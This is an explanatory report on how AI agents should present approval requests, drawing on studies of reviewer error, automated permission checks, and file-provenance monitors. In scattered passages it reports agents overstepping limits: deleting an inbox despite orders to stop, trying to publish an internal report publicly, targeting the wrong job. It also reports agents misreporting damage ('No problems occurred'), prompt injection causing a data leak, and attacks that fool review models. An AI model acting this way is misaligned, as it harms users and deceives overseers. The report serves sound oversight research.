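# How AI agents should present evidence to the people who approve their actions

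## What an approval request is and how a reviewer can go wrong

An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out a task, rather than only answering in text. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines an agent as a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, joined to ordinary software that can call and run external tools. An agent can search an inbox, edit files, change who may open a document, or pay a bill. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so many agents stop and ask a person before taking them. An approval request is the message that pauses the agent and asks someone to allow or refuse a specific action, and the reviewer is the person who answers it. The reviewer has usually not followed the agent's work, and the message may be all they read before deciding.

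### How an agent comes to ask

To move money or delete a file, a language model writes a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and supplies details such as the amount and account for a payment. Other software reads the call and carries it out, so the process can be paused between those two steps. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a proxy between the agent and its tools that compares each call with the user's rules, then forwards the call, blocks it, or shows the user a question.

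This software enforces the pause, which matters because an agent may ignore an instruction to wait. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and continued when told to stop.

Products differ in when they ask for approval, and a rule or another model determines which requests reach a person. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, has a Manual mode that stops for approval before most file edits, shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and network use. In plan mode, it proposes a set of changes for the user to approve together. In auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions, a second model reviews the actions and the user sees few routine prompts. Users cannot always tell which arrangement is in force. When Michael and Roesner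 tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, although they had selected the setting "Needs approval".

### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer may see a command, a summary, a plan, a trace, or some mixture of them.

A command is exact, but a reader may not know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counts uninformative prompts as a factor in 31 of the 290 reports it analyses, and gives the example of `python3 setup.py`. That command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. A summary is easier to read but leaves things out, and the agent has often written it. A plan covers many actions before anyone knows exactly what each will be. In Claude Code, a user can approve a plan and, with the same keystroke, let the edits that follow go ahead under auto mode.

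A trace is the step-by-step record of what an agent did, saw and wrote during a task. It contains the most detail but is tiring to read. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its plan, its actions, summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of twelve attempts ended in a wrong answer, even though the trace was available. In another task, a participant believed a log entry showing that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, when the cart held two. Because a trace can be wrong, it is useful to have a separate term, trusted record, for a log of actions and their effects made by software that the agent cannot edit.

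Even experts see only part of an agent's work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. The practitioners understood their agents mainly through what they could inspect, such as outputs, file changes and logs. They were much less sure what data the agents had used or what the agents had done out of sight.

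### An invented example and the four parts of a request

The following case is invented. An accounts agent asks to pay a known supplier €48,200 to a new bank account. Four facts bear on the decision:

- An email requested the change of account.
- The invoice matches the order.
- The supplier portal still lists the old account.
- Nobody has telephoned the supplier.

The agent's request reads:

> The supplier has emailed its new bank details, and its invoice matches our order in full. The €48,200 is therefore due and can go to the new account today. I recommend approval.

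The request is clear and polite, but it mentions only the first two facts. The supplier may really have changed banks, or the email may be from someone impersonating it. On these facts, the reviewer should hold the payment and have someone phone the supplier.

The request runs together four things that are better kept apart.

| Part | What it is | In the payment request | How a reviewer can check it |
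|---|---|---|---|
| Action | What the software will do after a yes | Pay €48,200 to the new account | Read the tool call, with the amount and account number |
| Evidence | Facts and records that bear on whether the action is right | The email; the match between invoice and order | Open the email, the invoice and the order |
| Rationale | The agent's own account of why the action is right | The sum is "properly due" and can go out today | Ask whether the evidence supports it |
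| Recommendation | The agent's advice on how to decide | "I recommend approval" | Look at how often such advice has proved right |

Each part can be wrong while the others are sound. Here the action is stated correctly and the invoice does match, but the evidence is incomplete and the rationale doesn't follow from it. A matching invoice shows that the company owes the money, but not which account should receive it. The request's first sentence also contains a smaller error. It states as fact that the supplier sent the email asking for the change, but the agent only inferred this.

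The recommendation adds no information about the payment, though it may well influence the reviewer. A request can omit it, as in Yan's study, where the prompts described each action and gave no advice. It is harder to say whether a rationale helps, since some experiments have found that AI explanations lead people to accept more wrong answers.

### Two errors

A reviewer can approve an action that should not happen or refuse one that should. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measure both errors in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Their unsafe approval rate is the share of bad requests that reviewers approve, and their legitimate approval rate is the share of harmless requests they approve. Judging an interface requires both rates, because one that frightens reviewers into refusing everything has an unsafe approval rate of zero but also blocks every harmless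 request.

In Yan's experiment, 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Yan compared three permission designs. The agent completed most of the required actions under all three, so they looked similar on that measure, but one design blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than another.

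The trade-off between approving bad requests and rejecting harmless ones depends on how common bad requests are. Hossain and colleagues had eighty volunteers judge twelve requests each, half of them harmless and half in breach of the user's instructions. Reviewers who saw a conventional prompt, with a short description of the action, approved 55.0% of the bad requests and 91.7% of the harmless ones. Another group, who saw the exact action, the user's original instructions and a full log of events, approved 32.5% of the bad requests and 87.5% of the harmless ones.

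That looks like a clear gain for the fuller format, and in the experiment it was. But no office receives bad requests half of the time. Suppose that 10 requests in 1,000 are bad and that reviewers behave just as the volunteers did. The fuller format then stops about two more bad actions and turns away about 41 more good ones. More generally, if *p* is the share of requests that are bad, the change pays when

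*p* × (fall in unsafe approval rate) × (loss from a bad action) > (1 − *p*) × (fall in legitimate approval rate) × (loss from refusing a good action).

With these numbers, a bad action has to do more than about 18 times as much harm as a mistaken refusal, even before counting the reviewers' time (a median of 38.6 seconds per decision with the log, against 16.3 with the short prompt). A payment of €48,200 to a thief would easily do that much harm, but a badly named file would not. This calculation is only an illustration, because each format had just twenty reviewers, and people probably check less carefully when one request in a hundred is bad than when one in two is.

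The harm a refusal does also depends on how the agent interprets it. Salerno and colleagues urge tool makers to let users distinguish between rejecting a single action and ruling out a whole approach. In the payment case, the reviewer wants to stop this transfer for now. If the agent took the answer to mean "never pay this invoice", a sensible refusal would lead to a dispute with the supplier.

Most of the concern in this field is about unsafe approvals, which can result from overreliance or approval fatigue. Overreliance is accepting an AI's output or proposal when it is wrong. Approval fatigue occurs when a reviewer examines requests less carefully after answering many, nearly all of them harmless. Michael and Roesner note that people who feel overwhelmed by prompts often grant more than they should. The practitioners Salerno and colleagues studied also varied how closely they looked, depending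 on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task and the time they had.

Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a reviewer can look ineffective because the interface hid the evidence. Not every bad approval should therefore be blamed on the reviewer's character. Someone who approves the €48,200 payment after reading the agent's three sentences may have been too trusting, but nothing on the screen mentioned the portal.

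### Why fluent writing is a poor guide

People treat how easy or hard reading feels as information. Psychologists call the ease "processing fluency". Schwarz et al. (2021), reviewing several decades of research, argue that people notice the feeling more readily than its source. A text may be hard to read because its argument is incoherent, or because the print is bad and the reader is tired, and readers easily mistake one cause for the other. They rely on the feeling more when they are short of time or preoccupied, as reviewers clearing a queue of approvals often are.

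Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that stood out well or poorly against a white background (*Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*). Participants judged the easily legible statements true more often than chance, and the less legible ones at chance level. According to *Processing of veracity cues*, this held whether or not the statements were true. Wording can have a similar effect. The literature review *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* lists an experiment by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh in which people judged aphorisms that rhymed to be more accurate than ones that did not.

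The colour result is less reliable than its fame suggests. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* reports two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them any truer, and a meta-analysis that casts doubt on the effect's robustness. None of the participants in these experiments were approving payments. The experiments make it plausible that smooth prose sways a reviewer, but they don't show by how much.

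However, the case against trusting fluency does not depend on a large effect. A colleague's muddled request may be a sign that they have not thought the matter through, so the reader can learn a little about the quality of the case from the quality of the writing. This does not work with a language model, which can write equally good sentences for a sound payment and a fraudulent one. The request would have been just as easy to read if it had mentioned the portal and the missing telephone call. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied a situation closer to the reviewer's and found that participants who accepted a wrong answer often justified themselves by saying that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process.

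Requests should still be well written. The same literature review lists a study by Song and Schwarz in which people were less willing to take up an exercise when the instructions were in a hard-to-read font. If approval works in a similar way, reviewers will refuse some good actions because the requests are badly written.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act already addresses part of this problem through its rules on human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that covers certain listed uses and certain regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot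 do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely, or over-rely, on a system's output automatically.

The article does not specify what an approval request should contain. Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, since a reviewer can know all about the bias and still never learn of the portal. The article is more concrete about remote biometric identification, where, with some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

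These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, applies them from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Paying suppliers is not among the uses in Annex III, so the accounts agent in the example would most likely fall outside Article 14.

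## Deciding which actions a person should review

A clear and honest request about the €48,200 payment would do no good if the agent never sent it, or if it reached a reviewer who had already clicked "allow" sixty times that afternoon. The protection a reviewer gives depends on two quantities:

share of dangerous actions stopped = (share that reach the reviewer) × (share of those that the reviewer refuses)

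Better wording can raise only the share of bad requests that the reviewer refuses. That share also depends on how many requests the reviewer has to answer and how often they are bad. The choice of which actions to send for review therefore limits what any format can achieve.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with an automated check, would become Claude Code's default. The evidence, presented in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), comes mainly from an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved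 the command, which never ran.

Testers refused only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode was equally effective throughout.

Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that the check allowed. It follows that 110 commands got past both, and that having a person review what the check allowed would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. The testers did worse than their average on the commands that the check missed, refusing only 5% of them.

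Usage data support the same conclusion. Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports involved automatic approval of this kind. Too many prompts may therefore not only tire users but also lead them to turn off the checks altogether.

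The gap between 3% and 39% is hard to interpret because users may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as finding it dull, too long or not what they had in mind. The 39% figure does suggest that people read plans before answering, but the 3% figure doesn't suggest the same for prompts.

### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic was defending a product change, and it or its vendor made every choice in the experiment. The design therefore deserves close scrutiny, though the gap is too wide for small flaws to explain.

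The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed something, so they may have been more careless than they would be at work. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people, and Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If people who click quickly were more likely to get through 50 prompts, some of the fall reflects that difference rather than fatigue.

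The 89% applies to commands that were clearly dangerous. Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses, the check detected the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. A request to "clean up" some proposed code changes, for example, does not authorise overwriting the project's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) deliberately used harder tasks that left the target or the risk of an action vague, and auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. More than a third of the actions that changed anything were edits to project files, which the check does not examine.

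The tester experiment also did not measure how many harmless commands each side would have refused. According to the engineering post, the check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in ordinary internal traffic. In Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks, it blocked 31.9% of the harmless actions it examined.

The most important limit for anyone designing approval requests is that the testers saw only bare commands. The commands were clearly dangerous, so most of the failures probably came from not reading, and a plainer statement of the consequence might have helped people who were skimming. The experiment can't settle this because it tested no other format. The 13.6% figure comes from one kind of prompt answered in bulk, so it doesn't set an upper limit on how well a person can review a good request.

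Anthropic's evidence from real use has different weaknesses. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they are a poor guide to how often harm occurs overall.

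In a blog post, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but pointed out that it still lets 11% through. He wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

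### The arithmetic of rare dangers

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests and 10 of them are dangerous. This rate is hypothetical, but the argument holds as long as dangerous requests are rare. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous requests would let about nine of the ten through.

Now add the usage figure. A reviewer who refuses 3% of prompts refuses 300 of the 10,000, so

share of refusals that concern a dangerous action = (10 × 0.136) ÷ 300 ≈ 0.0045

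or about one refusal in 220. The others may have been sensible for different reasons, such as a badly chosen file name. As a safety measure, though, refusing almost never turns out to have mattered, and the reviewer gets very little practice at recognising the cases where it does.

The same numbers show why a high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. A perfect reviewer here would approve 99.9% of requests, more than the 97% that real users approve. To find out whether people are paying attention, someone has to plant bad requests, as Anthropic did. (How often they should occur in a test is a matter for the section on testing.)

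A better format has limited benefit if the number of requests stays the same. If reviewers worked through all 10,000 at the pace of the full-log group that Hossain and colleagues tested, and matched its 67.5% catch rate, they would stop about seven of the ten dangerous requests, and the work would take roughly 107 hours. Nobody will review for that long, and the catch rate of anyone who tried would soon fall. If software could narrow the 10,000 to 100 requests that still included nine of the dangerous ones, reading them would take about an hour, and a reviewer with the same 67.5% catch rate would stop about six.

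### Habituation and rare targets

Research on security warnings partly explains why people stop looking. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured habituation, the weakening of a response to something repeated, over three weeks. They asked students to download and rate three phone apps each weekday from an app shop that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a notice listed the permissions the app requested. Four permissions were forbidden, including deleting photos and charging the user's credit card, and students had to pass a quiz on them before starting. The 102 students included in the analysis saw fewer than five notices a day on average, and about a third of the notices contained a forbidden permission.

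At the start, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those who always saw the same notice design rejected 55%, while those whose notice kept changing its appearance, with new colours, symbols or animations, rejected 76%. So attention faded even though the students saw only a few notices a day and knew exactly what to look for. A companion experiment using brain scans and eye tracking found that attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to cancel the decline over a working week.

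Habituation also spreads from one message to another. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues had 600 people sort pictures of Batman. Some had to dismiss a routine notice about their score after each picture. Then a single security warning appeared. When it resembled the routine notice, the odds that people clicked through were 2.6 times as high after fourteen notices as after none. The odds did not change reliably when the two messages looked quite different. To rule out tiredness, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead, and these participants reacted to it no faster late in the task than at the beginning.

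So an approval system should make a request to send €48,200 look different from a request to rename a file. Changing the look of every request would help less, since the constantly varied notices still lost eleven points in three weeks.

People searching for a target, such as airport screeners looking for weapons in X-ray images, miss it more often when it rarely appears. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. When "nothing here" is almost always the right answer, searchers tend to stop looking sooner and to need stronger signs before raising an alarm. Unlike habituation, this can happen even when the images don't look alike, so varying the design of approval requests would not prevent it.

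The experiments on approval fit this pattern only loosely.

| Study and condition | Share of requests that were bad | Share of bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, bare commands | One per session | 13.6% |
| Vance and colleagues, unchanging notices | About a third | 87% at first, 55% after three weeks |
| Yan, approving every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short prompt | Half | 45.0% |
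| Hossain and colleagues, full log | Half | 67.5% |

Anthropic's testers saw the smallest share of bad requests and did by far the worst. But they also read commands, while Yan's participants read plain descriptions, and nobody had told them what to watch for. In the rows below the first, performance doesn't consistently worsen as bad requests get rarer. People shown Hossain and colleagues' short prompt did worse than Yan's participants, even though they saw a larger share of bad requests. Rarity probably explains part of the 13.6%, but these studies cannot show how much.

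### Letting software look first

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, does most of its work in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can edit certain files and run local commands. Actions that reach outside the sandbox used to need the user's approval, unless the user had switched the restrictions off. With Auto-review, a separate model decides instead. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stay in the sandbox and 720 would have needed a user's approval. Auto-review approves 713 of the 720 and denies 7. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stops to ask the user after the other three.

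A person therefore answers 3 requests instead of 720, and each request serves as a warning because a check has already refused the action and the agent has found no way round. The illustration does not show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. Auto-review denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions. It denied 99.3% of attacks across three kinds of prompt injection. The rate was 90.2% when destructive deletions and other categories were included, although Trębacz and colleagues judge that most of the extra misses were not serious.

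They report that both hired attackers and automated attacks sometimes misled Auto-review into approving commands. It doesn't monitor what an agent does inside the sandbox, and a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looked harmless. The ratio of 720 to 3 will also vary with the work and the setup.

Reducing the number of prompts does not by itself make people careful. Yan let one group write standing rules for four kinds of action (spending, sending, deleting and reading private information), each set to "allow", "ask" or "never". The rules reduced the prompts from 18 to about 11 per person. Yet this design blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than approving every action one at a time. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. One likely reason is that the categories were too broad.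 "Spend money" covered both the airport ride the user wanted and a lounge pass nobody asked for, so the rule removed some prompts without separating good purchases from bad.

### Choosing what to ask about

A workable system sorts actions before anyone writes a request for approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual order, in which rules first block what must never happen, other rules then allow what is safe, and a person decides the rest. It sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Sorting too coarsely holds up safe actions, while sorting too finely makes the rules a lot of work to keep up to date.

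**Reversibility** comes first, because an action that someone can undo may not need approval. An action is reversible if a person could restore the earlier state before the harm is done. Drafting an email meets this test, but sending it does not. Sharing a document is only partly reversible, because the owner can withdraw access but people may already have read it.

The type of action is a poor guide to whether a person should review it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a common command for rebuilding a program. In one project it deletes temporary files, and in another it deletes the source code and its history. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace, gives a separate model a short report of what changed, and restores the old state if the model rejects the changes. On tasks that hid a destructive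 step inside an innocent-looking tool, harm occurred 7.8% of the time with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% for the six existing systems tested. Caper blocked only 1% of the matching harmless tasks. A trial run like this can replace many requests for approval, but not requests to approve payments, because restoring the workspace doesn't return the money.

**Reach** is how far an action's effects spread, and especially whether they leave the organisation. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, where people outside the company could have read it. An agent has good reason to stop and ask when an action involves money, outside recipients, shared systems, anything public or a large amount. Salerno and colleagues found similar thinking among the practitioners they surveyed, 81.3% of whom said they were more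 willing to grant access that was clearly bounded.

**Novelty** covers anything the agent chose for itself: a recipient, file or account that the user never named, or a step that does not obviously belong to the task. Anthropic describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name, and tried to delete it. Past approvals are weak evidence that a user would approve a new action. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only show that the user was tired. A third of the practitioners in the survey said that they had become less careful with requests over time, and the true share may be higher because people tend to describe their own behavior favorably.

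Applied to the invented accounts office, the criteria might sort the agent's work like this:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Reach | What is new? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply to a supplier | Yes | One mailbox | Nothing | Go ahead |
| Correct a supplier's postal address | Yes, from the change history | Internal records | The address | Go ahead and list it in a daily summary |
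| Pay 40 invoices to accounts on file | Rarely | Outside the company | Nothing | Ask once, about the whole batch |
| Pay €48,200 to a changed account | Rarely | Outside the company | The account | Ask separately, after a telephone check |
| Send the payroll file to an outside address | No | Outside the company | The recipient | Block |

The telephone check could itself be a rule, with the software holding any payment to a changed account until a staff member has logged the call. The reviewer would then not have to notice that the call is missing.

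Offices end up with too many requests because asking a person to review one large payment costs little compared with the possible loss. If a reviewer's time costs €1 per request, and mistaken refusals are ignored, even a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of frauds is worth asking about a €48,200 payment when more than about one such payment in 6,600 is fraudulent. Almost any large payment would pass that test on its own. But the calculation omits that each further request makes the reviewer a little worse at judging all the others. An office does better to decide how many requests its reviewers can read properly and use them for the cases that score worst on the three criteria.

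An agent must also decide whether to ask for approval of a plan or a single step. According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), most agents at the time worked through a task and let the user inspect the result at the end, which is too late for anything irreversible. Salerno and colleagues report that the 48 people in its user study preferred to confirm at points during the task. Experienced users seem to rely on interrupting the agent instead. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes usage data in which they approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often. Interruption works for an hour of programming, where a person can see things going wrong, but not for a bank transfer that takes a second.

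An agent should ask for approval of a whole plan when the reviewer's doubt is about the approach, or when many similar steps should all be approved or all rejected. A single step needs its own request when it is hard to undo and its details were unknown when the reviewer approved the plan. The 40 routine payments can share one approval if it covers only the listed payees, amounts and accounts, and the software enforces that list. If the agent then finds another invoice, or one of the suppliers sends new bank details, that payment needs its own request. An agent could still get around such a rule by splitting one large action into several small ones, a problem covered in the section on slanted requests.

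## Stating the exact action and its consequence

When an agent asks a person to approve an action, it has to make clear what will happen if they approve it. The agent must describe the next step accurately, but some harmful actions look harmless even when described accurately.

Hossain and colleagues build their paper around an approval request that leaves out the action's consequence. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and to send the external auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has hidden instructions, and it copies raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is the right recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. A reviewer who checks every detail in the prompt will find nothing wrong, but approving the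 request sends the auditor the rows that the user wanted to withhold.

They call this a cumulative authorization failure, meaning that the rules permit the action by itself, but it completes something the user has forbidden. A local violation is visible in the proposed call, as when an agent tries to send a file to a banned recipient. A red border may help people notice the recipient, but not the problem with report.csv, which lies in how the agent made the file.

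The effects of a command also aren't always visible in its text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a hypothetical agent that runs `cargo build`, a common command for compiling a program, on a project with a malicious component. The component reads the user's private login key and changes the user's settings, but the approval prompt shows only the build command. An approval request therefore has to cover both what led to the action and what the action will cause.

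### Four principles

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, around four principles.

The screen opens with the user's original restriction, word for word. The reviewer may have written it an hour ago, or may be a colleague who never saw it, and a paraphrase can lose the word that matters (here, "only"). Quoting the restriction also gives the reviewer a chance to notice if the software applies it incorrectly. Software can enforce a restriction only after it has been translated into a precise rule, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats that translation as an open research problem. For example, "do not share sensitive data" is hard to translate because what counts as sensitive varies with the situation. Existing systems typically leave the translation to a language model and do not check the result. This is a practical problem, since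 six of the 21 permission systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed let users write their rules in ordinary language.

The approval request should next state the exact action, taking the tool, file and recipient from a trusted record, not the agent's description. Agents can misreport their own work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers reports of file damage and leaks. Of the reports that mention how the agent reacted, 68% describe it carrying on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. These are all reports of failures, so the figure is weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary work. The approval must also apply only to what the reviewer saw. If the agent changes the attachment or the amount after approval, the software has to check again.

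The third principle is to state the combined consequence of the history and the pending action in a short statement directly above the buttons. In the invoice case, the statement is that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass it to the auditor. The statement does not call this a violation. The reviewer can compare it with the restriction, which is on the same screen.

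Finally, every claim must be open to checking. Each part of the statement links to the logged events behind it, which the reviewer can open, and where evidence is missing the screen shows a gap. Nothing on the screen is absent from a complete log. The ledger only saves the reviewer from having to find the relevant events and work out how they connect. (How to pick those events out of a long trace is the subject of the next section.)

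### Tracking where a file came from

The consequence statement depends on knowing what went into report.csv. From the trusted record the monitor, the software that checks proposed actions, builds a graph of files and other resources, with links for "derived from", "copied to" and "granted access to". When the agent writes a new file after reading several inputs, the file inherits the origins of all of them:

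origins(new file) ⊇ origins(input 1) ∪ … ∪ origins(input *k*)

When the agent selects raw rows and writes report.csv, the rows become one of the file's origins. When the agent asks to send the file, the monitor looks up its origins and compares the planned transfer with the user's restriction.

The rule is deliberately cautious. Some inputs may not have ended up in the file, but the rule ensures that the tracker never silently drops a sensitive one. This caution is hard to avoid with language models because they mix all their inputs together. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that developers can currently only assume that a model's output carries the labels of everything the model read. As a result, after enough steps, every file seems to derive from every input.

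*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) measured this "label creep" in simulated teams of agents, without running any language model. Sensitive labels spread less when agents were linked directly, because data no longer had to pass through intermediaries, and when only a few agents had the sensitive tools. But even an ideal layout could not prevent the spread, and the paper concludes that systems also need a safe way to remove labels. In an office, a person might have to decide whether a particular file is fit to release, which means another approval request.

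In the invoice case, the agent calculates the summary totals the user wanted by adding up raw invoice rows. The permitted file and the forbidden one therefore both derive from raw rows, so their origins alone can't distinguish them. Hossain and colleagues' monitor is meant to check how the agent made the file as well as what it used. This is feasible when the log shows a known operation, such as a sum, but much harder when a language model read the rows and then wrote the file itself.

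The ledger's own example, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", has the same weakness. It would also be true of a proper summary, so a careful reviewer relying on it might approve the bad file or refuse the good one. A description of the file's contents would be better where software can produce one, for example "report.csv contains 312 individual invoice rows and no totals".

Trackers also vary widely in accuracy. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares its own tracker, NeuroTaint, with an earlier system on 400 scenarios. NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928, and the earlier system had 0.522. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real flows a tool finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. NeuroTaint's developers also wrote the scenarios, and the tracker analyses runs offline, so the result doesn't show that a tracker could be as accurate while someone waits at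 an approval screen.

For file changes, software can avoid much of this inference by letting the command run and holding back its results. YoloFS, the system in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, keeps every change in a separate store and lists what the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed, so the user can accept or discard the changes. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents themselves noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were held until the user decided. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files. A list of changed files also wouldn't reveal the problem with report.csv unless the reviewer opened the file and remembered the restriction.

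### Keeping "unknown" apart from "violation"

The monitor gives one of three verdicts on a proposed action:

- **Unknown**, if the record of the relevant origins is incomplete.
- **Violation**, if the record is complete and the action's effect would breach the user's restriction.
- **Allowed**, otherwise.

A monitor that could only report "safe" or "violation" would have to treat missing evidence as one or the other. If it treated gaps as safe, an attacker could avoid detection by acting where the software logs nothing. If it treated them as violations, reviewers would get alarms without evidence and learn to dismiss the real ones. A "violation" verdict gives the reviewer a reason to refuse, whereas "unknown" means the reviewer needs more information, which may only require opening the attachment.

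Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor with part of the log missing. It caught 51 of 80 cumulative violations, compared with 69 when the log was complete. In this test the software blocked unknowns as well as violations, and the agent finished only 76.7% of its harmless tasks. They suggest instead sending unknowns to a person and naming the missing evidence, but they have not tested this.

### The experiment with 80 reviewers

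Hossain and colleagues compared four screens, including the short prompt and the full log whose results appeared earlier. Twenty people used each screen. The study's 960 decisions concerned email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

| Screen | Bad requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
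| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Exact details, original restriction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised as a ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points from the first screen to the last. Supplying information produced 22.5 points of that drop, and organising it produced the other 8.3. The least demanding improvement was to show the exact details of the action, which cut unsafe approvals by 11.7 points and added about seven seconds to each decision. Even an office that cannot track files can show these details.

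The evidence for the ledger is weaker. The last two screens contained the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of organisation. Adjusted for task type and for differences between people and scenarios, the ledger's estimated effect on unsafe approvals was −7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −19.7 to 3.8. The data are therefore compatible with people approving about 20 fewer unsafe requests in every hundred when using the ledger, or about four more. Comprehension was higher with the ledger, but that interval also includes zero. The clearest difference was in speed, with an estimated saving of 5.4 seconds per decision (interval 0.1 to 11.0). The analysis was exploratory and not registered in advance, so even this result needs repeating.

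Approvals of harmless requests fell at every step, from 91.7% to 85.8% overall. Some of the drop in unsafe approvals may therefore be because people became more likely to refuse any request (see the section on testing).

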